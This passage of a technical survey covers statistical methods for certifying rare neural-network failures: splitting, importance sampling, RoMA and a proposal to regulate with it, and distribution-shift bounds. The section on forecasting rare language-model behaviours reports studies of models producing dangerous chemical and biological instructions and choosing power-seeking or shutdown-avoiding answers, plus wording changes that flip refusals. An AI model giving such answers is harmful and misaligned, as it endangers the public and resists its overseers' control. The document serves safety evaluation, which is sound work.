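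The probability that remains below the threshold shrinks at each step by a factor whose distribution doesn't depend on the network. Each input has some share of the remaining probability below its margin. If the margins vary continuously, these shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, like the transformed deviations in conformal prediction. The factor is the largest of the N shares. It is at most u with probability u^N, so its negative logarithm has an exponential distribution with mean 1/N. These logarithms add up over the steps, so the number of inputs the algorithm removes before only failing ones are left has a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/p).

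The tester fixes a number of steps, m, and certifies the network if the first m removed inputs all have positive margins. The test certifies a network with p = ε with probability P(X ≥ m), where X is a Poisson variable with mean N · ln(1/ε). Choosing m so that this probability is at most δ gives a test with tolerance ε and error allowance δ. With N = 2 and δ = 0.001, Tit and colleagues need 69 steps for ε = 10^-10 and 177 for ε = 10^-30.

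They typically use about 50 queries for each replacement. The table shows the results of their formula for ε = 10^-9 and δ = 10^-5, along with the failure probability at which a network has a 50% chance of passing.

| Test | Steps | Queries | Failure probability with a 50% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, N = 2 | 73 | 3,650 | 1.7 × 10^-16 |
| Splitting, N = 20 | 505 | 25,250 | 1.1 × 10^-11 |
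| Splitting, N = 200 | 4,423 | 221,150 | 2.5 × 10^-10 |
| Zero-failure test | – | 11.5 billion | 6.0 × 10^-11 |

With two inputs, the test takes very few queries but rejects most networks whose failure probability isn't millions of times below the tolerance. With 200 inputs, it is more lenient than the zero-failure test and takes about 50,000 times fewer queries.

The algorithm as published returns a pass or a fail, plus a point estimate of p when the result is a fail. The same Poisson distribution gives a confidence interval for p if the tester lets the algorithm run until it reaches failures. Suppose it removes 2,763 inputs with N = 100. The 95% limits for the Poisson mean are roughly 2,660 and 2,866. Dividing them by 100 gives limits for ln(1/p), which put p between about 4 × 10^-13 and 3 × 10^-12.

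All of this assumes that each replacement is an independent draw from the noise below the threshold. In practice, the algorithm copies one of the other inputs and moves it about 50 times. With N = 2 there is only one other input to copy, so the replacement starts where the survivor is. Tit and colleagues prove that the error distribution approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves grows, provided each move has some minimum chance of landing anywhere. But this can still take far more than 50 moves, as it would in the example of the peculiar noise pattern. The error allowance δ therefore covers bad luck in the draws but not poor mixing. In the zero-failure test, by contrast, δ covers everything that can go wrong under independent sampling.

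Tit and colleagues also solve the problem of the camera simulator. Their moves act on Gaussian random numbers, which a fixed formula converts into noise. Each move mixes the old numbers with fresh ones and rescales the result so that it stays Gaussian, and nobody has to compute how likely an image is. A tester can use a simulator this way if they control the random numbers that go into it.

### Using gradients and weights

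Both algorithms need only scores. If gradients are available, they can steer the random walk toward lower margins. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, compared versions with and without gradients on a linear model whose failure probability they could calculate exactly. They ran each algorithm 200 times and counted a gradient as two queries. At p = 10^-6 the gradient versions were slightly more accurate, but the advantage disappeared with enough queries. At 10^-12 they were clearly better at every query budget tested. Tit and colleagues also note that methods of this kind tend to underestimate rare probabilities, because a few runs with very high estimates balance many that are too low. This is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the network look safer than it is.

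Importance sampling is the main alternative to splitting. The tester draws from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for it by giving each failure the weight

(density under the noise distribution) / (density under q).

The weighted average is again an unbiased estimate of p. But q has to cover every important group of failures, and finding them all is hard. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies the method to an MNIST network with two layers of 20 units. It uses integer programming, which requires the weights, to find the most likely failing input in each part of the failure region. Even for this small network, there were a huge number of these points. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling works poorly when the input has many dimensions.

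### Rare outputs of language models

The same question arises for language models when the input is random text instead of random noise. A language model reads a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token, and we want to know how likely a prompt from a given distribution is to produce a particular unwanted output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a test in which they could measure this probability. They used three small models with one, two and four layers and generated random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The model always output its highest-scoring token. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

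They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once. These measurements are uncertain for the rarest targets, which appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling methods with activation methods. The importance sampling methods use gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score, then sample prompts that contain those tokens more often. The activation methods don't search for prompts that produce the target. The best of them records the model's internal activations (the numbers computed just before the scores), splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different prompts. This gives n² artificial activations from n prompts, and the estimate is the share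 of these that produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method. A normal curve fitted to the target's margin barely beat guessing the same constant for every token. However, many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton corrected all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in the field doesn't have.

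They also describe a model for which no search could work. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, and an almost-right input is no closer to succeeding than any other. The probability of each output is still easy to state, because the hash behaves like a random number. Splitting would fail on this model for the same reason it fails on the isolated noise pattern.

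### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applies multi-level splitting to the same benchmark. Its random walk moves through the model's activations instead of prompts. Activations are continuous, so the walk can take small steps, whereas changing one token can completely alter a prompt's meaning. The margin is the target's score minus the highest other score, and the thresholds rise toward zero because the target is the rare event here.

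The random walk depends on how likely different activations are, and no formula exists for that. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian. In their tuning runs, the error measure was typically five times higher with a Gaussian. The method therefore estimates how often the fitted distribution produces the target, and even perfect mixing would not remove the difference from the real model. They attribute their worst underestimates, on the hexadecimal prompts, to this mismatch.

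Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton's error measure gives 6.7 points to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. By that measure, the recombination method beats splitting because it usually overestimates. When both errors count about equally, splitting does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties on the two-layer model. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which the measure counts as an infinite error unless the estimates are corrected first. For a safety audit, a method that reliably overestimates may be preferable to one that is right on average, but neither comes with a stated error allowance.

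These experiments all concern a single token from a small model. Parulekar and Liu report that other researchers have begun working on complete responses. Dorman and colleagues (2026) use random walks through whole generated texts. Angell and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed, alter the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then reweight its outputs.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

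A deployed language model usually samples its tokens at random, so a query that has produced nine hundred harmless answers can still produce a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of a harmful answer to a given query its elicitation probability. They forecast the largest elicitation probability among many more queries than they have tested.

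Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggest that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their test set and extend it to larger n. For example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4, then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the extended line, it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold, so the worst query in 10,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

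They tested the forecasts on Claude models from 2024 with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of the ten highest.

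The forecasts worked better for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the elicitation probabilities were larger. The average absolute error was 0.05 overall and 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where the model had at most a 50% chance of choosing the harmful answer on every test query.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single model call but requires access to the model's token probabilities. A tester who sees only text has to sample each query many times. In a smaller experiment that sampled responses this way, with 100 to 500 per query, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

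The forecasts extend at most three powers of ten beyond the test set and assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption. Even without attackers, the zero-failure argument supports claims from 1,000 queries only about the worst 0.3% of queries, at 95% confidence. Claims about rarer queries assume that the line stays straight beyond the measured range.

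## Fitting a curve to the scores: RoMA and the 2026 proposal to regulate with it

Multi-level splitting uses extra queries to search for rare failures, whereas RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates how often they occur from about a thousand ordinary noisy inputs. It fits a bell curve to one score from each output and calculates from the curve how often that score would be high enough to count as a failure. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) modelled the method on aircraft certification, where the most serious failures must be rarer than one in a billion operating hours. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators use RoMA to decide whether high-risk AI systems may be deployed.

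### From a thousand scores to a failure probability

RoMA needs black-box access to the network's scores. For a single input, it works as follows:

1. Draw n noisy versions of the input and run the network on each. Levy and Katz mostly used 1,000 versions with uniform noise.
2. From each output, record the highest score of any class other than the one the network gave the clean input.
3. Check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test.
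4. If they don't, transform the scores and test again. If they fail again, stop without a result.
5. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. With c as the score at which an error counts as a failure, compute z = (c − μ)/σ and report 1 − Φ(z) as the failure probability.

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The Box-Cox transformation in step 4 replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ = 0. Software chooses the λ that brings the transformed scores closest to a normal distribution, and the same formula transforms the cut-off c.

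In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the raw scores of 10,000 noisy images were not normally distributed, but they passed the normality test after being transformed with λ = 0.534. The transformed scores had a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The same transform changes the cut-off from 0.6 to about −0.45, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the fitted failure probability is about 1 in 10,000.

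The result depends on the cut-off as well as the curve. Levy and Katz ignore a wrong label if its score is below 0.6, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when the network's confidence is low. In their other example, the highest score for a wrong label has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and they report a robustness of 95.91%. But if a network's scores add up to 1, as they usually do, any wrong label that scores above 0.5 becomes the network's answer. According to the same fitted curve, 49% of the noisy images have a wrong label scoring above 0.5. The failure probability is therefore about 4% if the system handles every low-confidence answer safely, and at least 49% if it acts on the label regardless of its score.

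### What the curve adds to the data

Suppose none of 1,000 noisy images fails. Without assumptions about the scores, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.3%. If the cut-off lies five standard deviations above the mean score, RoMA's estimate of the failure probability is 3 × 10^-7, ten thousand times lower. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the scores keep following the bell curve far beyond the highest score in the sample.

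If the assumption were true, RoMA would need far fewer samples than the zero-failure test. RoMA ignores the slight uncertainty in the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 scores, but allowing for it at 95% confidence only raises the result to about 8 × 10^-7. The zero-failure test needs roughly 4 million samples to establish that bound.

Levy and Katz write that the Anderson–Darling test guarantees a sound result because it prevents the algorithm from treating a non-normal distribution as normal. But the test can't detect departures from normality in parts of the distribution that the sample doesn't reach. Suppose the scores follow a perfect bell curve except for one noise pattern, with a probability of 10^-4, that makes the classifier confidently wrong. A sample of 1,000 misses this pattern 90% of the time. When it does, the sample looks like any other from a normal distribution, and no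 goodness-of-fit test can reveal the missing pattern. RoMA then reports an error probability of 3 × 10^-7, when the true probability is about 350 times higher.

RoMA's normality test may pass even when the sample contains a failure. One score just beyond five standard deviations typically raises the Anderson–Darling statistic by roughly 0.05, while the test as Levy and Katz use it rejects normality at about 0.57. RoMA could therefore report a failure rate of a few in ten million from a sample with one failure in a thousand. A tester who uses RoMA should at least count the failures in the sample and compare that rate with RoMA's estimate.

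The tail can also be heavier than the fitted curve's without any hidden pattern. Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom looks almost exactly like a normal curve and would usually pass the test with 1,000 samples. At five standard deviations, it gives a failure probability of 7 × 10^-6, about 25 times what the normal curve gives.

### How often the scores are normal

Levy and Katz tested RoMA on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The raw scores passed the normality test for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images. With the transformation, the algorithm produced a result for 90% of images at one noise level and for 82% of the queries in an experiment across many levels. A tester who averages these results doesn't know how the network behaves on the missing images, which may well be unusual.

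When RoMA stops without a result, Levy and Katz suggest increasing the sample size. This could help if the first sample failed the normality test by chance, but a larger sample normally makes the test more likely to detect a deviation from normality. Scores between 0 and 1 always deviate somewhat, because a normal distribution has no limits. A large enough sample will therefore always fail, and a pass means only that the sample was too small to reveal the deviation.

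They also found that the transformation worked best at medium noise levels, which they argue are more relevant. For a vehicle camera, however, road conditions determine which noise matters, regardless of how well the curve fits.

The fitted failure probabilities ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could set a separate robustness threshold for each class, such as a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs. This is useful and doesn't depend on the fitted curve. With a thousand noisy versions of each image, the experiment produced about ten million outputs, so counting the failures would have measured rates of this size very precisely.

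### The comparison with exact failure rates

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, checked RoMA against Exact Count, an algorithm that uses the weights. It divides the input space into regions until each is provably safe or provably unsafe, then adds up the unsafe volume. They report that RoMA's error never exceeded 1%. The comparison covers six small artificial networks:

| True failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Exact Count time | RoMA time |
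|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 min | 8 min |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 min | 8 min |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 min | 8 min |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 min | 8 min |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 min | 8 min |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 min | 7 min |

The 1% is an absolute difference in percentage points. An error of that size matters little when the failure rate is 50%, but a method with that error can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a hundred. The network that fails least often still fails on more than a tenth of its inputs. At that rate, counting failures in 1,000 samples would also typically be off by about one percentage point, so the experiment gives no evidence that the curve is more accurate than counting, and it doesn't test the extrapolation to rare failures.

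Levy and colleagues also ran both programs on five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with about 300 internal units. RoMA took between 10 and 16 minutes per network and estimated failure rates of 0.8% to 2.8%. Exact Count reached its 24-hour limit on all five without an answer. RoMA was faster, but without exact answers to compare against, nobody knows how accurate its estimates for these networks are. The summary in Levy and Perl's proposal gives ACAS Xu as an example of a network small enough to calculate exactly, which could lead readers to think the 1% figure covers it.

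### Language models and typing errors

The same study applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, which classified sentences as positive or negative. When the noise consisted of replacing words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of the 1,821 sentences with one version and 75% with the other.

They then simulated typing errors by replacing single characters. The scores failed the normality test even after the transformation, but the estimated robustness was still close to the true value. The estimate was 94.44% for one version (true value 94.61%) and 93.94% for the other (true value 93.84%). They could calculate the true values because a sentence has few possible one-character errors. A sentence with 50 letters has 1,250, so a tester can try them all without fitting a curve or taking a random sample.

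Levy and Perl take the agreement as a sign that RoMA can be accurate even when the scores aren't normally distributed, though they accept that it can't support a formal certificate in that case. Failure rates near 6% are again common enough to measure by counting failures, so the result doesn't show whether the fitted tail would be accurate for rare errors.

### From one input to a whole class

Each RoMA result applies to one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to a whole class by running it on 100 images and averaging the results. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 weights, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, although all the airplane images showed the same aircraft model, the Airbus A320-200.

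To bound the error caused by using only 100 images, they apply Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n independent values between a and b exceeds its true mean by t or more with probability at most

exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²).

Levy and colleagues allow an error of five percentage points, so t = 0.05. A robustness score can lie between 0 and 1, so b − a = 1 and the formula gives an error probability of exp(−0.5), or 61%, which is too high to be useful. They instead set the range at five standard deviations on either side of the average, estimated from the same 100 scores. This gives error probabilities below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for five other classes.

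Hoeffding's inequality doesn't permit this substitution, because a and b must be limits that no value can cross. Suppose noise always makes the network fail on 5.2% of the images in a class and never on the others. A sample of 100 images has a 0.5% chance of missing all the vulnerable ones, which would give an estimate of 100% when the true value is 94.8%. An error of more than five points is therefore about a thousand times more likely in this case than the reported 0.0005%. The reported figure also assumes that each of the 100 fitted curves is right.

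A tester can bound the average failure probability for a class with fewer queries and without fitting a curve, by drawing a new image of the class for each trial and adding noise to it once. If 126 such images produce no failure, the average is at most 5%, with the same 0.16% error allowance reported for ships.

Even a valid bound would cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, since gRoMA skips the rest, which are 6.3% of clean images for the tested network. Mu and Lim's tower robustness counts such errors. On CIFAR-10, the average they guarantee, calculated from the share of certified images, was above 90.6% for a network trained for random noise and slightly above 80% for an adversarially trained one. In contrast, adversarial training did better in PRBench, which leaves out errors on clean images.

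Mu and Lim's bound depends heavily on the settings of the individual tests. At their default settings, a 10% tolerance and a 10% error allowance, even a network that passes on every image would get a guarantee of only 73.6%, so the figure of 90.6% must come from stricter settings. They also treat the pass rate on 10,000 test images as the pass rate for the whole population. If 95% of the images pass, allowing for sampling error at δ = 10^-5 lowers the rate by about one percentage point.

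### A claim about most inputs

A buyer may want to know that few individual road signs are vulnerable, which an average doesn't directly show. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) derives a result of this kind for controlled systems, with starting states in place of images and random disturbances in place of noise. The argument uses Markov's inequality and applies equally to classifiers.

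If more than a fraction a of all signs had a failure probability above b, those signs alone would push the overall failure rate above a · b. A certificate that the overall rate is at most a · b therefore also certifies that at most a fraction a of signs have a failure probability above b.

With 11,508 successful trials, each on a new sign, the tester can certify an overall failure rate of at most 0.001 at δ = 10^-5, so at most 10% of signs have a failure probability above 1%, and at most 1% have one above 10%. Both bounds hold together at the original confidence because they follow from the same certificate. To show that at most 1% of signs have a failure probability above 1%, the tester must certify an overall rate of at most 0.0001, which takes 115,124 signs.

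Photographs of different signs may be harder to collect than noisy versions of the same sign. Wu and colleagues recommend several disturbances per state when states are scarce. For the road signs, 1,811 photographs with 100 noisy versions each would support the last claim if no version fails. This raises the number of queries to 181,100 but requires only about a sixtieth as many photographs.

Such a claim is easy to get wrong because it has two levels. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier theorem of this kind was invalid because it used the same samples for both levels. Even a valid claim doesn't identify which signs are vulnerable.

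### The proposal by Levy and Perl

Levy and Perl argue that AI regulation lacks a numerical limit on failure rates like the one in aviation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and demonstrate robustness, and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for similar measurements, but neither specifies an acceptable failure rate or a test for it. Ordinary benchmarks don't fill this gap. Levy and Perl cite a study in which leading language models switched between refusing and fulfilling harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after minor changes in wording.

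Levy and Perl propose that an authority first publicly set the highest acceptable failure rate and define the range of inputs and noise that the test will cover. They regard this as a political decision, like setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. The developer or an independent body would then run RoMA and gRoMA on the finished system, which would pass if the upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than the acceptable rate. The testers wouldn't need the weights, and they would repeat the test after every significant update.

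If the scores aren't normal, Levy and Perl offer two alternatives. One is exhaustive evaluation, which is practical only for small sets of inputs. The other is to test only noise that does produce normal scores, for example by replacing words instead of characters, and to mark the rest as uncertified. This makes the certificate easier to obtain, but users will still make typing errors. In the BERT experiment, typing errors caused more failures than word replacements, so narrowing the test would have excluded the more harmful noise.

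The proposal describes the AI Act's duties as taking effect during 2026. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Regulators therefore have more time to choose a test.

### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. They take the aviation limit of 10^-9 failures per operating hour and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The requirement is

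Σ w_i · P(failure under condition i) ≤ 10^-9,

where w_i is an estimate of how often condition i occurs. The developer then collects images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, simulates each condition, runs gRoMA and compares the result with the limit.

They call this example a proof of concept and say it shows that the method's statistical properties hold under realistic industrial conditions. But they report no network, images or measurements, so the example only illustrates how a test might be organized. They acknowledge that a full validation would need a real deployed system.

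Several details would have to change before anyone could run the test. The limit applies to an hour of driving, while RoMA estimates the failure probability of a single noisy image. Levy and Perl give electronic noise a weight of 1 because it is always present, but this treats an hour of noise as a single draw. If every misread frame counted as a failure, the limit per frame would be about 10^-14 at 108,000 frames an hour. A system that combines many frames could tolerate a higher error rate per frame, but the developer would have to test the combined system.

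The sum also treats the conditions separately. Glare on a scratched lens may be far worse than either problem alone, and electronic noise accompanies both. The test starts from images with a correct detection, so it leaves out every pedestrian the network misses in a clear picture. Those misses are surely among the failures that matter most for braking.

The test as described needs too many samples to be run. Levy and Perl say that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a tolerance of 10^-9 requires at 99% confidence. They don't give the result, which is about 2.3 × 10^18 images. Testing one noisy version of each would take about 5 billion years at the 70.9 milliseconds per image in the PROVERO example. The zero-failure test needs 4.6 billion images for the same claim, which is still impractical for most developers.

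### Separating the threshold from the test

Levy and Perl discuss many of the method's limits. RoMA is an academic tool without a long industrial record. The authority may define the wrong range of noise. Random sampling can miss a small region of catastrophic failures, so an unsafe system can be certified. The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the tested range or deliberate attacks. They conclude that these problems limit where the framework applies but don't undermine it.

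The missed region is a more serious problem because it affects the certificate inside its stated range. Repetition may not reveal the region, although the certificate is presented as falsifiable because anyone can repeat the test. If a network has a failure mode with probability 10^-4, ten repetitions with 1,000 fresh samples each have a 37% chance of all missing it and giving the same reassuring number.

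The first stage of the proposal is much stronger than the second. Publishing a tolerance before the test forces somebody to take responsibility for the accepted risk, and it stops a developer from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. A numerical limit also gives an outside tester something definite to check, unlike a description of the developer's internal procedures. These benefits do not depend on RoMA, since an authority could set the tolerance in the same way and use a Clopper–Pearson bound for the decision. Levy and Perl name conformal prediction and other distribution-free methods as future work.

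The authority would then have to choose a tolerance that sampling can verify. For 10^-6 at δ = 10^-5, the zero-failure test takes 11.5 million trials, or about nine days of computing at the speed above. A claim about road scenes in general would also need 11.5 million independent scenes with reliable labels, which would probably cost far more than the computing. Aviation's methods don't provide an easier way to verify 10^-9 for a network. As Levy and Perl explain, aviation certifiers inspect software's source code and development process rather than establishing that figure by random testing, and neither kind of inspection works well for a network's weights.

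Levy and Perl want developers to retrain a rejected model and test it again, as part of their routine for releasing software updates. Unless the authority divides the error allowance among the attempts, a developer with an unsafe model can eventually pass by luck. With RoMA, developers could also adjust the noise range or the transformation until the scores look normally distributed, so the authority would have to set both of those as well as the tolerance.

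## When the real noise differs from the sampled noise

A certificate covers only the noise that the tester sampled. If the cameras in the delivered vehicles are slightly noisier, the tester needs a bound on how much the extra noise could change the certified result.

### Adding the shift to the tolerance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let τ be an upper limit on this distance between the sampled noise and the real noise. "The network fails" is one event, so its probability can rise by at most τ:

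failure probability under real noise ≤ p + τ ≤ ε + τ.

The last step still holds with confidence 1 − δ. For example, if the certificate is for ε = 0.001 and the shift is 0.0001, the bound is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition of the distance that makes the bound easier to picture. If we pair each draw of sampled noise with a draw of real noise so that the two are identical as often as possible, the distance is the probability that they differ. Identical inputs produce identical outputs, so the real noise can cause extra failures only in the pairs that differ.

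### A 5% error in the noise level

The bound is often useless for images. Suppose a tester adds independent Gaussian noise to the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and the real noise has a standard deviation 5% higher. The total variation distance between the two noise distributions is about 0.67, so a certified upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability rises to about 0.67 under the real noise.

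The distance is large because small differences across 784 pixels add up. The sum of the squared pixel errors is about 10% higher under the stronger noise, while chance changes it by only about 5%. Anyone who knows the clean digit can therefore guess correctly 83% of the time which noise produced a single noisy copy. To keep τ below 0.001, the tester would have to know the standard deviation to within about 0.006%. For the road-sign photograph, which has 150,528 numbers, the limit is about 0.0005%.

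A tester who knows both formulas can calculate a better bound. Among all networks that fail on at most 0.1% of the weaker noise, the one that fails most often on the stronger noise is one that fails whenever the sum of squares is high. It fails on about 14% of the stronger noise, which is much less than 67% but still far above the tolerance.

Most networks don't respond to the sum of squares in this way. A linear classifier, for example, might have a margin of 0.50 on the clean digit, which varies under the sampled noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. It fails if the margin falls by at least five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Noise that is 5% stronger raises this to about 1 in a million. Both probabilities are well below a tolerance of 0.001.

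### Comparing margins instead of images

The tester can get a smaller distance by comparing the distributions of the margin instead of the distributions of the noisy images. Every event about the margin, such as "the margin is below 0.2", is also an event about the image, because the image determines the margin. But many events about the image, such as a high sum of squares, can't be expressed through the margin. The largest difference in probability over margin events therefore can't exceed the largest over all image events, a result known as the data processing inequality. For the linear classifier, the distance falls from 0.67 to 0.024.

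To make this comparison, the tester has to record real noisy images with the camera that the vehicles will use, submit them to the network and compute their margins. A tester with enough real images for this may no longer need the shift bound, because estimating a small difference in failure rates takes far more images than running the zero-failure test directly on real images.

A limit on the distance between the images themselves is more widely useful because it holds for every network. However, testers can easily detect large shifts but not the small ones for which the bound is informative. A few real recordings would be enough to detect the 5% error above, but if τ is 0.001, no test on 100 real images can tell the two kinds of noise apart with more than 55% accuracy. Testers therefore have to use knowledge of the camera to justify a limit that small.

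### Small changes to every input

The total variation distance between two noise distributions can be 1, its maximum, even when the noisy images differ only slightly. For example, suppose a camera rounds each pixel to a whole grey level, but the tester samples Gaussian noise without rounding. Rounding moves each pixel by at most half a level, yet the distance is 1 because the Gaussian noise almost never lands exactly on a whole level.

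Aolaritei and colleagues therefore allow two kinds of shift at once. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the first as moving all draws by up to a fixed distance and the second as moving a fraction of the draws by any amount. Total variation is the special case where the distance is zero. According to *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the method to planning, the fraction raises the rank of the conformal threshold and the distance adds a constant to the threshold.

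For a margin certificate, the tester subtracts the distance from the certified margin and adds the fraction to ε. Suppose the lowest margin in 11,508 samples of the linear classifier is 0.11, and each noise pattern is paired with the same pattern made 5% stronger. The two margins in a pair differ by at most 0.025, except with a probability below one in a million. The certified margin under the stronger noise is therefore 0.085. The tolerance is still practically 0.001, compared with 0.025 using total variation for the same network.

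This calculation works because a linear classifier's response to stronger noise is known. For other networks, a small change to the pixels can shift the margin a lot, and a black-box tester can't rule that out by sampling. The tester has to assume a limit on that shift or measure the margins under real noise.

### Robust conformal prediction

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) adjust the conformal threshold to allow for the shift. They want a region that contains whole runs of a real control system, but can sample only from a simulator. As in the segmentation work, they train a small network to imitate the system, then enlarge the region of the network's predictions by a calibrated error threshold. A run's score is its largest scaled error at any time step. By the data processing inequality,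 a limit τ on the shift between the distributions of simulated and real runs also limits the shift between the distributions of their scores.

Ordinary conformal prediction would choose the threshold for a coverage of 1 − ε. The robust version aims for a higher coverage on the simulator,

(1 + 1/m) · (1 − ε + τ),

where m is the number of calibration runs and the first factor corrects for m being finite. With m = 10,000, ε = 0.20 and τ = 0.15, the threshold is about the 9,500th smallest score instead of the 8,000th. A region that contains 95% of simulated runs must contain at least 80% of real ones, which is the ε + τ bound used in reverse. If τ is at least as large as ε, the simulator coverage would have to be 100% or more, so no threshold works.

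At low tolerances, even a small shift can greatly increase the number of samples needed. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.001 under real noise, the tester must certify 0.001 − τ under sampled noise. If τ is 0.0009, the zero-failure test needs 115,124 samples at δ = 10^-5 instead of 11,508.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter with a neural network controller and on an unstable oscillator. They created the "real" systems by increasing the noise in the simulator. The last two columns show how many of 300,000 shifted runs had a score below the threshold.

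| System | Noise variance | Allowed τ | Estimated shift | Promised coverage | Ordinary threshold | Robust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | × 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 70.86% | 88.58% |
| Quadcopter | × 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 49.64% | 80.50% |
| Oscillator | × 1.9 | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 55.73% | 95.87% |

The ordinary threshold fell short of its guaranteed coverage in every case, while the robust one met its guarantee. On the oscillator, the ordinary threshold's coverage dropped by about 21 percentage points, nearly as much as the estimated shift, so the ε + τ bound isn't always pessimistic.

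The results for the final regions are less clear. On the quadcopter, both the ordinary and the robust region contained all 10,000 shifted test runs, because the region around the predictions was already too large. The correction raised the final region's coverage only on the oscillator, from 56.52% to 95.91%.

The guarantee also depends on knowing τ. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that users usually don't know τ and would have to estimate it from data. They checked their own bounds with 300,000 runs from each system, thirty times the size of the calibration set. Anyone with that many real runs could calibrate the region on them and wouldn't need τ. The method is more useful when engineers can bound the shift by other means, such as a sensor's manufacturing tolerances.

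### Combining simulations with a few real trials

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, assume no limit on the shift. They describe two existing ways to combine simulated and real trials. One assumes a gap between simulation and reality, so its certificate is valid only if that assumption is correct. The other measures the gap by repeating the same trial in both, which is often impractical with robots.

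Chen and Weng's method extends the running score for tests that can stop at any time. The tester keeps a score for every possible value of the average result, such as every possible failure rate, and rules out a value once its score reaches 1/δ. Before each real trial, the tester uses a set of simulators to determine how strongly the next outcome will change each score, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier outcomes well. Only real outcomes enter the scores, so bad simulators can make the final interval wider but not invalid. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower than those of existing methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials.

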